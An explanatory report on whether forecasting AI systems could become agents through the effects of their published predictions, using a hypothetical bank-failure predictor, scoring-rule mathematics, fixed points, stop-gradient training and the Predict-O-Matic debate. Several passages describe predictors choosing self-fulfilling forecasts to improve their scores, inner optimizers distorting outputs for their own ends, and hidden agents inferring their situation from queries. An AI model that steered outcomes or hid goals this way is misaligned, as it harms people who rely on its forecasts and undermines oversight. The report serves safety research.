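# Can myopic or non-acting AI systems become agentic through indirect influence?

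## What a predictor is, and what would make it an agent

In AI safety, a predictor is a system whose only outputs are probabilities or forecasts. Researchers call a predictor that answers people's questions an oracle. They usually contrast predictors with agents, which select their outputs because of the effects those outputs will have. Predictors are appealing because a system that only reports how likely things are seems to have no aims, however capable it becomes. But people act on forecasts, so a predictor still changes the world, and those changes can affect its later questions or training data. Researchers disagree about whether this indirect influence could turn a predictor into an agent.

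In 2006 the Federal Reserve described to its examiners a "viability" model that uses 11 financial variables to estimate the probability that a bank will fail or become critically undercapitalized within two years. That model is for supervisors. Imagine a far more capable successor whose only output is a public web page, updated every morning, showing the probability that each bank in a country will fail within two years. Depositors would read the figures, and a high enough one might start a run that makes the bank fail.

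Real banks are sturdier than this example suggests. *Failing Banks* (2025), a study of American bank failures, finds that weak finances predict most of them, and that self-fulfilling runs on healthy banks are an uncommon cause. For the period since deposit insurance was introduced, simple regressions given one bank that will fail and one that will not can identify the failing one about 90 to 95% of the time. So a published figure would mostly reflect trouble that was already there. The example is still useful because the system produces only one number, which makes it simpler to ask whether such a system could want anything, such as for a bank to fail. Here "want" means only that the system picks its figures for what they will lead to, whether or not it is conscious.

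### How training shapes a forecast

A modern predictor is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. In training, developers run it on past cases whose outcomes they know and compute a loss, a number that is higher for worse forecasts. They then compute the gradient, which is how fast the loss rises or falls as each parameter changes, and shift every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many repetitions, the forecasts fit the data. Deployment is the use of the finished system on cases whose outcomes nobody knows yet. An episode is the stretch of activity that a single score covers, such as one forecast and its outcome for the bank predictor or a whole game for a chess program.

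Write p for the reported probability that a bank fails, and let y be 1 if it does fail and 0 if it survives. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, review the two commonest losses:

- Brier score: (p − y)²
- Log score: −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened

For the log score, that means −log p when the bank fails and −log(1 − p) when it survives. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that developers first train large language models on this same loss, with the next piece of text as the outcome. A language model that has had only this first phase of training is therefore a predictor of text.

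Both losses are proper scoring rules: a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually holds. The algebra for the Brier score is short. If the true probability of failure is q, the expected loss from reporting p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term contains p, and it is zero when p equals q. With q at 20%, the average penalty is 0.16 for an honest report, 0.25 for a report of 50%, and 0.20 for a report of zero. The log score is also lowest on average when p equals q, but it penalizes confident errors far more. A forecast of 1% for a bank that then fails gets a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score, which cannot exceed 1, and 4.6 under the log score, which has no upper limit.

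The leftover term, q(1 − q), drops out of the argument because q stays the same whatever the forecaster reports. John McCarthy stated this condition in 1956 as the assumption that the forecaster cannot influence the predicted event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes him and notes that most later work relies on the same assumption. A public bank forecast violates it. Once publication changes q, the leftover term also depends on p, and the algebra no longer shows that honesty scores best.

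Training a network to minimize a loss does not necessarily give the network the goal of minimizing it. The training procedure uses the loss to determine how to change the parameters. After training, the network turns inputs into outputs, and the loss need not appear anywhere in that computation. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a bottle cap. A designer searched among possible shapes for one that keeps water in, so the cap is the product of optimization, but it does not perform any search itself. A low-loss predictor may be similar, although training can in principle produce a network that runs its own search.

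### What counts as agency

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) divides agency into three pillars, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the range of actions open to a system. Intelligence covers knowledge and the ability to acquire it and reason with it. Goal-directedness is the capacity to hold preferences about the environment and act on them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue in the paper that loss of human control requires all three, so removing any one would remove most of the danger. They propose the Scientist AI, a highly intelligent predictor with no goals and few affordances.

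The bank predictor can be arbitrarily intelligent, and it needs intelligence to forecast well. Its affordances depend on who acts on its output, even though that output is only a single number between 0 and 1. A forecast that leads people to move billions in deposits gives the predictor more influence than one nobody reads, and the output format doesn't show which situation it is in. The case that the predictor is safe therefore depends mostly on whether it is goal-directed.

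The 2025 paper's test for that pillar is whether a system breaks a symmetry by "preferring one environmental outcome to another (all else being equal)". A chess program passes because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier (a system that sorts inputs into categories) does not pass if it was trained on the plain log score, which only rewards agreement with the observed data. But Bengio and colleagues say the classifier does have a preference if its developers count errors on one category double.

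In the last example, doubling the weight on failures moves the best report from q to 2q/(1 + q) under either loss, so a bank with a 20% chance of failing gets a published figure of 33%. This biases the forecast towards failure without giving the system a preference about what happens to the bank. Assuming the 20% already accounts for reactions to publication, the system would publish 33% whether doing so ruined the bank or brought in a rescuer, because it doesn't choose the figure for its effects.

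This is why this report defines an agent in terms of the effects of its actions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a causal definition, in which an agent is roughly a system that would behave differently if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so the rock is not an agent.

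This test is harder to apply to predictors than to firms and rocks. Imagine two towns with identical banks, where depositors in one panic at any forecast above 30% and depositors in the other never read the forecasts. A predictor that understands both towns may well report different figures, because the banks' real chances differ. On a plain reading, it has adapted to the effects of its output, but it has only forecast correctly. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes forecasting the consequences of one's own outputs from choosing outputs to bring consequences about. It would be evidence of choosing if the predictor departed from the accurate report in whatever direction produced a particular result, or if it chose among several accurate reports by where each leads. The paper also proposes a statistical sign of intention,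 which is that the system reliably produces an outcome that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach.

Accounts differ on what must happen inside a system for it to count as an optimizer or an agent. For Hubinger and colleagues, an optimizer must search among options and rank them by an objective that it represents explicitly, so whether a system qualifies depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets a looser standard, under which a system plans as an agent does if it does something close enough to using a model of the world to select outputs whose outcomes rate well by its criteria. Carlsmith adds that systems that can only answer questions may still count as agents, but that a system that writes out a plan on request does not count unless it does so to promote its own objectives.

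Other definitions would exclude some predictors from the start. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) requires an agent to keep track of the state of its environment between interactions, so a bank predictor that handles every query afresh could never qualify. This is a reasonable way to stop companies from marketing every chatbot as an agent, but it is less useful to a depositor who wants to know whether the predictor's figures influence deposits, whatever the predictor is called.

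### Four conditions that people run together

A predictor's outputs can change the world without the predictor trying to change it, though arguments about predictors often blur this distinction. Four things may be true of a system, and some can hold without the others. Its outputs may have effects. Those effects may return to it through a later input, a score or new training data, any of which can be called a return path. Some process may select the system for those effects, which means keeping or strengthening it because of what its outputs caused. Finally, the system itself may represent the effects and pursue them, and only then is it an agent in the sense used here.

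| System | Output has effects | Effects return | Selected for the effects | Represents and pursues them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer | If someone acts on the reading | Yes, as a later temperature | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Yes, by its designer | No |
| Published opinion poll | Sometimes | Yes, in the next sample | Usually not | No |
| Chess program | Yes, on the board | Yes, in the next position | Yes | Yes, within the game |

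The thermometer example shows how little the first two columns establish. Someone reads 27 degrees and opens a window, the room cools, and the thermometer then registers a temperature that its own reading helped to cause, so the return path is complete. But the manufacturer chose the thermometer for its accuracy, and would have chosen the same one if nobody ever opened a window.

A thermostat shows goal-like behaviour, which here means behaviour that keeps reaching the same end state after disturbances, whether or not anything in the system represents that end. If someone opens the door on a cold night, the room still returns to 20 degrees. The setting on the dial even looks like a goal, but the device has no model of what its switch does. Kenton and colleagues imagine altering the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat would keep switching the heater on as the room got colder.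 A designer who knew about the change would have built the thermostat differently, so on their account the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, while the thermostat alone is not. Similarly, in machine learning they count a training process that adapts a system to its environment as an agent, but generally not the frozen network it produces.

The opinion poll comes nearest to the bank predictor. Voters may stay at home because a poll shows their side far ahead, and the next poll samples those same voters. Editors mostly judge pollsters on accuracy, which looks like the opposite of selection for effects. The two can merge. If a poll helps to produce the result that it forecast, the pollster's record improves partly because of the poll's influence, and editors who hire on that record are rewarding influence without knowing it. A campaign that commissions ten polls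 and releases the one most likely to rally its supporters is selecting for effects quite openly. In neither case does the poll, a table of percentages, pursue anything. (The campaign does.)

Chess programs get a yes in every column, though the last yes is qualified. A program that searches ahead represents the positions its moves would lead to and picks the move with the best result. Carlsmith counts AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program for chess and similar games, as an agentic planner for this reason, but says that the models of a related program, AlphaGo, don't extend beyond the Go board. Being an agent within a game doesn't imply having goals outside it. The classification is also less certain for a network that proposes a move at once, with no visible search. Such a network may have learned something that works like planning, or just a large number of good habits, and we can't tell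 which from its win rate alone.

What a system is selected for can also differ from what it pursues. In Hubinger and colleagues' comparison with evolution, natural selection favoured both plants and humans for their reproductive success, yet plants pursue no goals and humans often pursue goals other than reproduction. Some people, for example, decide against having children. A process that rewarded a predictor for its influence might therefore leave it with no goal, or with a goal other than influence.

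For the bank predictor, the first three columns depend largely on arrangements outside the system: whether the public sees its figures, whether it receives next quarter's accounts, including the withdrawals, as input, and whether developers retrain it on outcomes it helped to cause. The last column depends on what training has produced inside the system.

Bengio and colleagues argue that a goal needs a persistent state to keep track of it, and that a predictor without memory has none. But a published probability changes newspapers, balance sheets and later queries, and these persist, so a system that outputs only probabilities might still pass information to itself through them.

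A myopic system gives no weight to anything beyond the current step or episode, so it should have no reason to sacrifice accuracy today for influence next year. It is less clear whether myopia also removes the reason to influence the outcome it is forecasting today, or whether training for myopia produces a myopic system.

Feedback through data might also resemble the pursuit of a goal. If developers keep retraining a predictor on data from a world that its earlier forecasts have changed, the whole cycle might push towards one end state and return to it after disturbances, as a thermostat does, even though no part of the system aims for that state.

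## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Researchers call a prediction performative if publishing it changes the probability of what it predicts, as the bank predictor's figures might. The word comes from the philosophy of language, where "I promise" is a performative utterance because saying it makes the promise. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the idea into machine learning with the example of a lender whose model rates an applicant as a bad risk. The lender charges the applicant more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely than the model estimated.

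A forecast can also make itself less likely to come true. One projection from the summer of 2014 put the number of Ebola cases at up to 1.4 million by early 2015 if nobody intervened. The real number was far lower, partly because the projection alarmed governments into acting, according to an account quoted in *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)*. Some forecasts are made to help prevent what they predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes American school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that schools can help them graduate.

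### Fixed points

Write f(p) for the true probability of an event once a forecaster has published the probability p. If nobody reacts to forecasts, f(p) is the same number for every p, and the forecaster only has to find that number. If people do react, f(p) varies with p, and an honest forecaster needs a figure that is still correct after everyone has read it. Such a figure satisfies

f(p) = p

and mathematicians call it a fixed point of f. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty, because at a fixed point the published figure matches what the forecaster believes after publishing it.

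If f has no sudden jumps, it has at least one fixed point. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the graph of f starts on or above the diagonal line where f(p) = p, ends on or below it, and must meet it somewhere. A graph with a jump can skip over the line. Boeken and colleagues give a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic, in which a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%, and distancing always works. A forecast of 80% then leads to few cases and a forecast of 20% leads to many, so no published forecast could be correct.

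Other events have several fixed points, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which forecast to publish. Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that an election pollster can always find a figure that the vote will confirm and that leaves the winner unchanged. But there may be other figures that the vote would also confirm, even though publishing them changes the winner.

The bank predictor can face the same choice. Imagine a bank whose depositors stay calm at any published figure up to 30%, in which case its true chance of failing within two years is 5%. A published figure of 70% or more starts a run, and the chance of failure becomes 99%. Between those figures the chance rises in a straight line:

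- f(p) = 0.05 for p up to 0.3
- f(p) = 0.05 + 2.35(p − 0.3) for p between 0.3 and 0.7
- f(p) = 0.99 for p from 0.7 upwards

This function has fixed points at 0.05, 0.99 and, on the sloping part, about 0.485. The middle one is unstable. Suppose the forecaster starts slightly above it, at 50%, and keeps replacing its forecast with the probability that the forecast would produce. Its forecasts go from 50% to 52%, 57%, 68%, 94% and 99%, and stay there. If it starts slightly below the middle point, at 47%, its forecasts fall to 45%, 40%, 29% and 5%. A forecaster that corrects itself like this would therefore settle at the middle point only if it started exactly there.

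Both stable forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but 99% scores better than 5%. At a fixed point the forecast matches the true probability, so the expected loss comes only from the remaining uncertainty. Under the log score, that loss is about 0.199 at 5% and 0.056 at 99%, and the Brier score ranks them in the same order. Suppose a developer tests two predictors on many banks like this one, and one always publishes 5% while the other always publishes 99%. If the developer keeps the predictor with the better record, it will be the one whose forecasts ruin the banks.

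This process selects for certainty, and it favours forecasting failure only because failure is the more certain of the two outcomes. If the bank had less than a 1% chance of failing when depositors stayed calm, forecasting survival would score better. The chance may well be that low for a sound bank in ordinary times, and the same process would then favour the forecast that keeps depositors calm. Selection therefore favours whichever outcome is easiest to forecast, regardless of whether it is good for anyone.

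### When a wrong report scores best

In the example so far, the best-scoring report was at least correct. This is not generally true. Take a second bank, whose depositors react a little to every forecast, so that

f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p.

Each extra 10 points on the published figure adds 5 points to the true chance of failure. The two match only at 60%, so an honest forecaster publishes 60% and has an expected Brier loss of 0.24. If it publishes 100% instead, the true chance rises to 80% and the forecast is off by 20 points, but the expected loss falls to 0.20.

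This follows from the formula for the expected Brier loss, (p − q)² + q(1 − q), with q = f(p). Moving the report from 60% to 100% raises the first term, the penalty for inaccuracy, from 0 to 0.04. But it lowers the second term from 0.24 to 0.16, because an event with an 80% chance is less uncertain than one with a 60% chance. Substituting f(p) for q simplifies the whole loss to 0.3 − 0.1p, so every increase in the published figure improves the expected score. Under the log score, the forecaster's best report is about 82%, which makes the true chance about 71%. The best report is below 100% because the log score sets an infinite penalty for ruling out something that then happens.

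For any best report strictly between 0 and 1, setting the derivative of the expected Brier loss to zero gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − ½).

The left side is the error in the report, and f′(p) is the slope of f, which measures how much the true probability changes when the report changes slightly. The error is zero only if the slope is zero or the report is exactly 50%. The first bank's best report was honest because f is flat around 99%, where a small change to the report doesn't affect depositors. If the slope is positive, the best report is further from 50% than the true probability is, so the forecaster gains by exaggerating.

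A scoring rule is strictly proper if the honest report is the single best one when forecasts have no influence. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every such rule, not only the Brier score, there are worlds with only one fixed point in which some other report scores better. If f is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, apart from reports at the very edge of the range. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that strictly proper rules can reward an expert for manipulating the world through predictions.

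Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts a bank run, with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Honest reports of 10% and 90% each have an expected Brier loss of 0.09. But under their function, a report of 100% would make the true chance of a run 94.6%, for an expected loss of only 0.054. A forecaster that only minimized its expected loss would therefore report that a run was certain.

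### Stability and optimality

Perdomo and colleagues draw the same distinction for whole models. They call a model performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that results from deploying the first. They call it performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is evaluated on the data its own deployment produces. When the model is a single published probability and the scoring rule is strictly proper, the stable reports are exactly the fixed points. For the second bank, the stable report is 60% and the optimal one is 100%.

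Neither property implies the other, but Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together if the loss is sufficiently well behaved and the data don't shift much when the model changes. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that you can check whether a model is stable by looking only at the data it produces. Checking whether it is optimal requires knowing how the world would have responded to every alternative model.

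The difference between a stable forecast and an optimal one matters for agency because, to find the optimum, a system or its training process needs information about what unpublished forecasts would cause. Repeated retraining on the latest data can reach a stable point without that information, under suitable conditions. If a predictor reliably finds optimal forecasts in new situations, that is some evidence that it has learned to weigh the effects of its outputs.

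### How far the best report can stray

When a forecast has little influence on the event, the report with the best expected score must be nearly accurate. Let L be the largest slope of f, so that moving the report by one percentage point never moves the true probability by more than L points. For a yes-or-no event under the Brier score, a bound from Oesterheld and colleagues implies that the best report differs from the resulting probability by at most L/2. If L is below 1, there is only one fixed point, and the best report lies within L/(2(1 − L)) of it.

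When L is 0.1, these limits are 5 points of error and about 5.6 points of distance from the fixed point. When L is 0.5, as for the second bank, they are 25 and 50 points, and the report of 100% has an error of 20 points and is 40 points from the fixed point. The incentive to misreport is therefore small for most forecasts, because few people act on them, but it becomes serious for a predictor that a whole market watches.

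Their simulations show how far off a score-maximizing forecaster's reports would be within these bounds. For yes-or-no events with a straight-line f, the worst cases reached the bounds whenever the slope was 0.5 or less. They also generated 1,000 random worlds with five possible outcomes each and solved 948; the rest took too long. The average distance between the best report and the true probabilities was 0.10, roughly equivalent to overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by 7. The average distance from the fixed point was 0.15. These averages are a poor guide to ordinary forecasting because forecasts have a great deal of influence in these worlds, where switching a confident forecast from one outcome to another redraws all five probabilities.

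For yes-or-no events, a better scoring rule can solve the problem in theory. Given a limit on the forecast's influence, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that keep the error arbitrarily small. But they also prove that under any rule with this guarantee, the stakes vary enormously from one probability to another. A human forecaster might receive millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half, and an AI trained on such a rule might learn very little about the range where the stakes are low. For three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the forecast's influence.

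Even where these rules work, they make reports nearly honest but still reward some honest reports more than others. If a yes-or-no event has several fixed points, the highest or lowest one always scores best. A forecaster that publishes only accurate figures could therefore still have a reason to push events to one end of the range.

### Blind, settling and choosing predictors

All of these results concern a forecaster that maximizes its expected score, taking into account how its forecast affects the outcome. A trained predictor may not do this. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, call an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores the effects of a prediction when choosing it, and consequence-aware if it takes them into account. It is useful to divide consequence-aware predictors further, because a predictor can account for its effects in order to be correct without comparing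 the effects of different predictions.

A blind predictor forecasts each bank as though nobody would read the figure. A settling predictor treats its own influence as one more fact about the world and adjusts its figure until the figure agrees with its consequences. A choosing predictor compares the scores that different figures would earn, with all their effects, and publishes the best. Suppose that without any published forecast the first bank has a 5% chance of failing and the second a 30% chance. Under the Brier score, the three would report the following:

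| Predictor | First bank (runs possible) | Second bank (mild reactions) |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 5%, correct | 30%, but the true chance becomes 45% |
| Settling | 5% or 99%, depending on where it starts; correct | 60%, correct |
| Choosing | 99%, correct | 100%, but the true chance becomes 80% |

Only the choosing predictor steers the outcome, because it compares ruin with survival. A settling predictor that starts from 60% can also ruin the first bank, but it makes no such comparison. Nobody could tell from a single correct forecast of 99% which predictor made it. Their forecasts would differ if the calm bank's chance of failure fell from 5% to 0.5%. Survival would then be the more certain outcome, so the choosing predictor would switch to 0.5%, while a settling predictor that started from 60% would still end at 99%.

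Training on historical data doesn't determine which of these three habits a developer gets. Rubi and Johannes explain that the oracle's predictions had no effect on anything in that data, so all three fit it equally well. They consider complete blindness the safest but unlikely to arise by default, and they don't know how to train for it. They are also uneasy about a system that settles on a fixed point without choosing it, because nobody knows in advance which fixed point it will reach.

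### Training with a stop-gradient

A stop-gradient blocks learning through one chosen route of influence and leaves the others open. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson show that blocking the route through the world pushes a predictor towards fixed points.

The second bank makes the mechanism easy to follow. The published figure affects the expected Brier loss in two ways. It enters the scoring formula directly, and it changes the true probability f(p), which enters the same formula. The full gradient adds the two contributions:

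- Direct route: 2(p − f(p)), which is p − 0.6
- Route through the world: f′(p)(1 − 2p), which is 0.5 − p

Their sum is −0.1 at every p, so training on the full gradient always raises the figure, up to 100%. A stop-gradient treats f(p) as a constant, so only the direct route remains. Training then moves the figure toward 60%, the fixed point, from either side and stops there. For the first bank, the same procedure ends at 5% or 99%, depending on the starting figure, and small disturbances drive the figure away from 48.5%.

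Ordinary training often includes this block without anyone adding it. When a developer trains a predictor on an observed outcome y, the gradient of (p − y)² treats y as a constant, 0 or 1, even if an earlier forecast helped cause it. Treutlein and Hudson show that if the predictor publishes a forecast, sees the outcome and then updates this way, its average update follows only the direct route. Similar results hold for prediction markets. A trader with a small share of the market hardly moves the price and so profits mainly by being accurate, which keeps the market's forecast close to a fixed point.

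Other training methods restore the incentive to influence outcomes. Policy-gradient methods, used in reinforcement learning, try various outputs and strengthen those that score well. An output's score includes any gain from influencing the outcome, so these methods would raise the second bank's figure to 100%. Treutlein and Hudson warn that a search among learning algorithms could restore the incentive less visibly. If developers keep the algorithm with the lowest total loss over a whole episode, they may favour one that improves its score by influencing outcomes, even though each update contains a stop-gradient.

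Even with a stop-gradient in training, the finished network may also follow a different objective on new cases. And a predictor that searches for fixed points may still reach a terrible one. Treutlein and Hudson therefore think it safest to use oracles only to predict things they can't influence. Among oracles that do have influence, they prefer those trained with a stop-gradient, because their reports are honest and they don't select among fixed points for a purpose.

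### The Predict-O-Matic

Many of these ideas reached AI safety researchers through fiction. In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a company's staff argue about what their new forecasting machine will do. An intern notices that many of its answers will come true because people believe them, so the machine must choose among several valid predictions. The narrator worries that the machine will make the world dull and predictable, and imagines endless tyranny as "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error".

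A mathematician objects that the learning algorithm only shifts the machine's outputs towards what it has already observed. Such an algorithm might never find a fixed point and instead cycle between forecasts, as it would in the Covid-19 example, where each forecast produces the opposite result. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, where anyone who can change an outcome can bet on something unlikely and then make it happen, so the market may reward people for creating surprises.

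At the end, the narrator turns out to be a strategically thinking cluster of connections inside the machine. The learning algorithm keeps this cluster because it is useful for prediction, but the cluster also distorts some outputs for its own purposes. Researchers call such a part an inner optimizer. It searches for outputs that serve some objective, which may differ from the training objective. This danger doesn't depend on fixed points, since an inner optimizer could use any output that affects the world. Demski did not intend any of the characters to be wholly right.

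John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that such a machine would not make self-fulfilling prophecies by default, and offered the prize for a good account of what could go wrong. The machine's model of the world might include an object called the Predict-O-Matic whose forecasts tend to come true, but the machine would have no special reason to identify that object with itself. It also can't take an answer's effects into account while working out that answer, because it doesn't yet know what the answer will be. Maxwell compared the machine to an aspiring neuroscientist, who has a brain but must learn how brains work by observation, like everybody else.

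Evan Hubinger replied in the comments that training tends to favour simple networks. A network that models itself could store its method of prediction twice, once for making predictions and once as a fact about the world, but sharing one copy is simpler. A network that shares one copy has in effect recognized itself. John_Maxwell answered that someone can expect two staplers to work alike without believing they are the same stapler. Hubinger's argument makes self-recognition more plausible, but self-recognition isn't enough for a predictor to start steering. A predictor that recognizes itself can work out which reports are fixed points, but it would still need some reason to prefer one of them.

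Lukas Finnveden replied that if a predictor's outputs affect the outcomes used to score it, training will tend to discard networks whose published forecasts fail and keep any that happen to find fixed points. He agreed that a predictor trained only on data it couldn't affect, and then frozen, probably wouldn't behave this way. Whether a predictor could affect its training data seems a better guide than whether it is self-aware, because developers can check where the data came from much more easily than whether a network recognizes itself.

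### What kind of answer the machine gives

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out that the dispute had left open what the machine outputs. It could report the most likely outcome, a full probability distribution, or a random sample from that distribution. For one bank, a full distribution is just a number. For the text of a future inauguration speech, it would need a probability for every possible speech, far too many to write down. The most likely outcome may also be very atypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which almost never happens. Kosoy concluded that it would make most sense for a machine predicting such complicated things to output samples.

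Sampling forecasts at random can produce self-fulfilling prophecies even when a machine doesn't model its own influence. Kosoy's model has two possible outcomes, which can stand for survival and failure in a long series of similar banks. A bank survives 99% of the time when the machine forecasts survival and always fails when it forecasts failure. The machine treats the failure rate as constant, estimates it from past outcomes, and forecasts failure with that probability.

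Suppose the machine announces failure for 10% of banks. All of those fail, and so do 1% of the rest, so the observed failure rate is 10.9%. The machine raises its estimate and announces failure more often, which causes more failures. Kosoy argues that it ends up announcing failure every time, unless its initial beliefs rule out part of the range. This result depends on the form of the answer. If the same machine reported only the most likely outcome and its initial beliefs favored survival, it would announce survival every time, 1% of banks would fail, and its answer would stay the same.

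*Predictors as Agents*, an essay about systems that predict their own future observations, originally drew the stronger conclusion that a powerful predictor would output whichever future it could predict best, and so would behave like an agent. In the essay's example, two colleagues, Alice and Bob, suspect each other of plotting. If the system predicts that Alice will denounce Bob, Bob spreads rumours about her and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace and she supports him.

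The essay's author later retracted this argument for generative models, which produce samples. If such a model predicts one future 70% of the time and another 30%, and both predictions always come true, the new data will contain the two futures in the same proportions. The model already matches those proportions, so training on the new data doesn't push it towards the future that is easier to predict. In Kosoy's example, if one prediction fails even 1% of the time, the proportions drift towards the one that never fails. This drift depends on how reliably each prediction fulfils itself, and it occurs without the model comparing the two futures.

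### Self-fulfilling prophecies without a self-model

In a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, John_Maxwell accepted that a machine with no special awareness of itself could still arrive at fixed points, and described several ways this might happen. In one, the machine believes that some forecasting system, perhaps a rival, is always right. It drafts a story of the future in which the rival gives the first bank a 60% chance of failure, then works out that depositors would react and raise the chance to about 76%. Because this contradicts its belief about the rival, it changes the rival's forecast to 76% and works out the reaction again. It repeats this until the forecast and the resulting chance are both 99%, which makes the story consistent.

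When pressed, Maxwell was less sure that this would happen every time, since a revision that fixes one part of the story may spoil another. But consistent stories would still be among the most plausible, and a good search would tend to find them. Some methods for generating text keep many candidate continuations and drop the improbable ones. If the machine's model of the world assumes that the rival never errs, such a method would keep only the stories in which the rival's forecast comes true.

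Another route is nested simulation. The machine models the future in enough detail to include a copy of itself, which models a further copy, and so on until one copy runs out of computing power and fails to produce a forecast. The copy above it predicts a world without that forecast. The next copy up predicts a world in which people have read that prediction, so each level applies f once more, as in the sequence from 50% to 99%. This depends on the innermost copy failing first, because if the outermost machine ran out of computing power before the others, there would be no forecast to publish.

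A machine can reach a forecast that stays the same after people read it, without any simulation, if operators ask it the same question several times. Each time, its data include its last answer and the public's reaction to it, and its answers change until they settle on one figure. Two predictors with no information about themselves could also reach such a forecast if each received the other's forecasts as data.

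Demski gave a similar example in which one person often does what the machine predicts when the prediction is clear enough to follow. The person's behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and the predictions that work best as suggestions become established. In Demski's view, the machine and the person together carry out an optimization that ends in a fixed point, though neither is searching for one.

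## How a system without memory can meet its own earlier outputs

An agent carrying out a plan that takes months needs a record of its progress, which it usually keeps internally. In their 2025 proposal for the Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues say this record contains the agent's goals, the attributes that define it, and its situation in the world, which it updates as new observations arrive. They therefore design their predictor to be stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing between queries. Each query goes to a fresh instance, identical queries get identical answers, and any internal mechanism for reading a long input is reset. If the argument is right, a stateless predictor can't pursue a hidden goal over time because it has nowhere to store one.

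*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a language model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the user has to include anything it needs from an earlier exchange in the new prompt. Chat programs seem to remember a conversation because they send the earlier messages, including the model's own replies, back with each new one.

Bengio and colleagues (2026) call a predictor stateless if its output depends only on the current query and it has no writable memory that lasts from one query to the next. But the network's parameters do persist, and they are the same for every query, so they could encode a fixed preference. The world also persists, and the next query describes it. Of the items on the 2025 list, only the agent's situation needs constant updating, and a query can supply that information. Bengio and colleagues concede that a hidden agent could try to infer its situation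 from the wording of a query. The 2026 version of their argument relies mainly on how they train the predictor, with statelessness as an extra precaution.

In a toy example from the 2026 paper, a predictor steers a number without any memory. The number moves up or down by one at each step. Before each step, the predictor reads the current number and publishes the probability of an upward move. Any published probability between 25% and 75% becomes the true one, so every report in that range is correct. One such predictor reports 75% when the number is below 10, 50% when it is at 10, and 25% when it is above 10. Starting from zero, the number first reaches 10 after 20 steps on average. In the long run it spends about 93% of its time within two steps of 10, and if somebody moves it to 40, it drifts back. The predictor is perfectly accurate, and it needs no memory because the number it reads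 contains all the information about the past that it uses.

### The return paths

A forecast comes back to the system most directly when somebody quotes it in a new query. A depositor might write that the bank predictor said in March that their bank had a 12% chance of failing, and ask whether anything has changed. The query contains the exact figure, its date, and evidence that at least one reader took it seriously. This can happen within seconds of publication. An operator who logs queries can easily detect it by searching for the system's name or for figures that match its past answers.

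A predictor can also encounter the effects of its earlier forecasts less directly, through the news. Suppose its daily input includes a newspaper report that customers withdrew a fifth of a bank's deposits last week. If an earlier forecast helped cause the withdrawals, the report reflects its effect, mixed with the effects of everything else that worried depositors. That effect may take a few days to appear in a news report and several months to appear in the bank's accounts. The journalist may not know about the connection, and if the article doesn't mention the forecast, a search of the logs would miss it. Developers could measure the effect by withholding forecasts for a random selection of banks and comparing withdrawals, though bank supervisors might object to an experiment on depositors.

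Retrieval can also bring back an old answer word for word without anyone asking for it. In retrieval, a program searches a store of documents and adds the relevant ones to a query before the predictor receives it. If the store holds an analyst's memo that quotes one of the predictor's forecasts, the forecast may reappear years later in an answer to a user who never sees the memo. The people who maintain the store are best placed to notice this, if they record where each document's contents came from.

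Retrieved forecasts can distort later ones even if the predictor has no goal. Suppose 5% of banks of some type fail, and one bank's accounts lead the predictor to put its chance of failure at 20%. Later the predictor reads the same accounts along with a memo that repeats the 20% forecast, and treats the memo as the view of an independent analyst with separate evidence. It multiplies the odds of failure by 4.75 for the accounts and by 4.75 again for the memo, so its forecast rises to 54% although nothing about the bank has changed.

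Labeling the 20% as the predictor's own figure would help prevent this double counting. But Bengio and colleagues suggest leaving references to the AI out of queries, so that a hidden agent has less information to use. That precaution conflicts with the label, and it also omits one cause of withdrawals from the query, which makes the forecast less accurate whenever depositors are paying attention to it.

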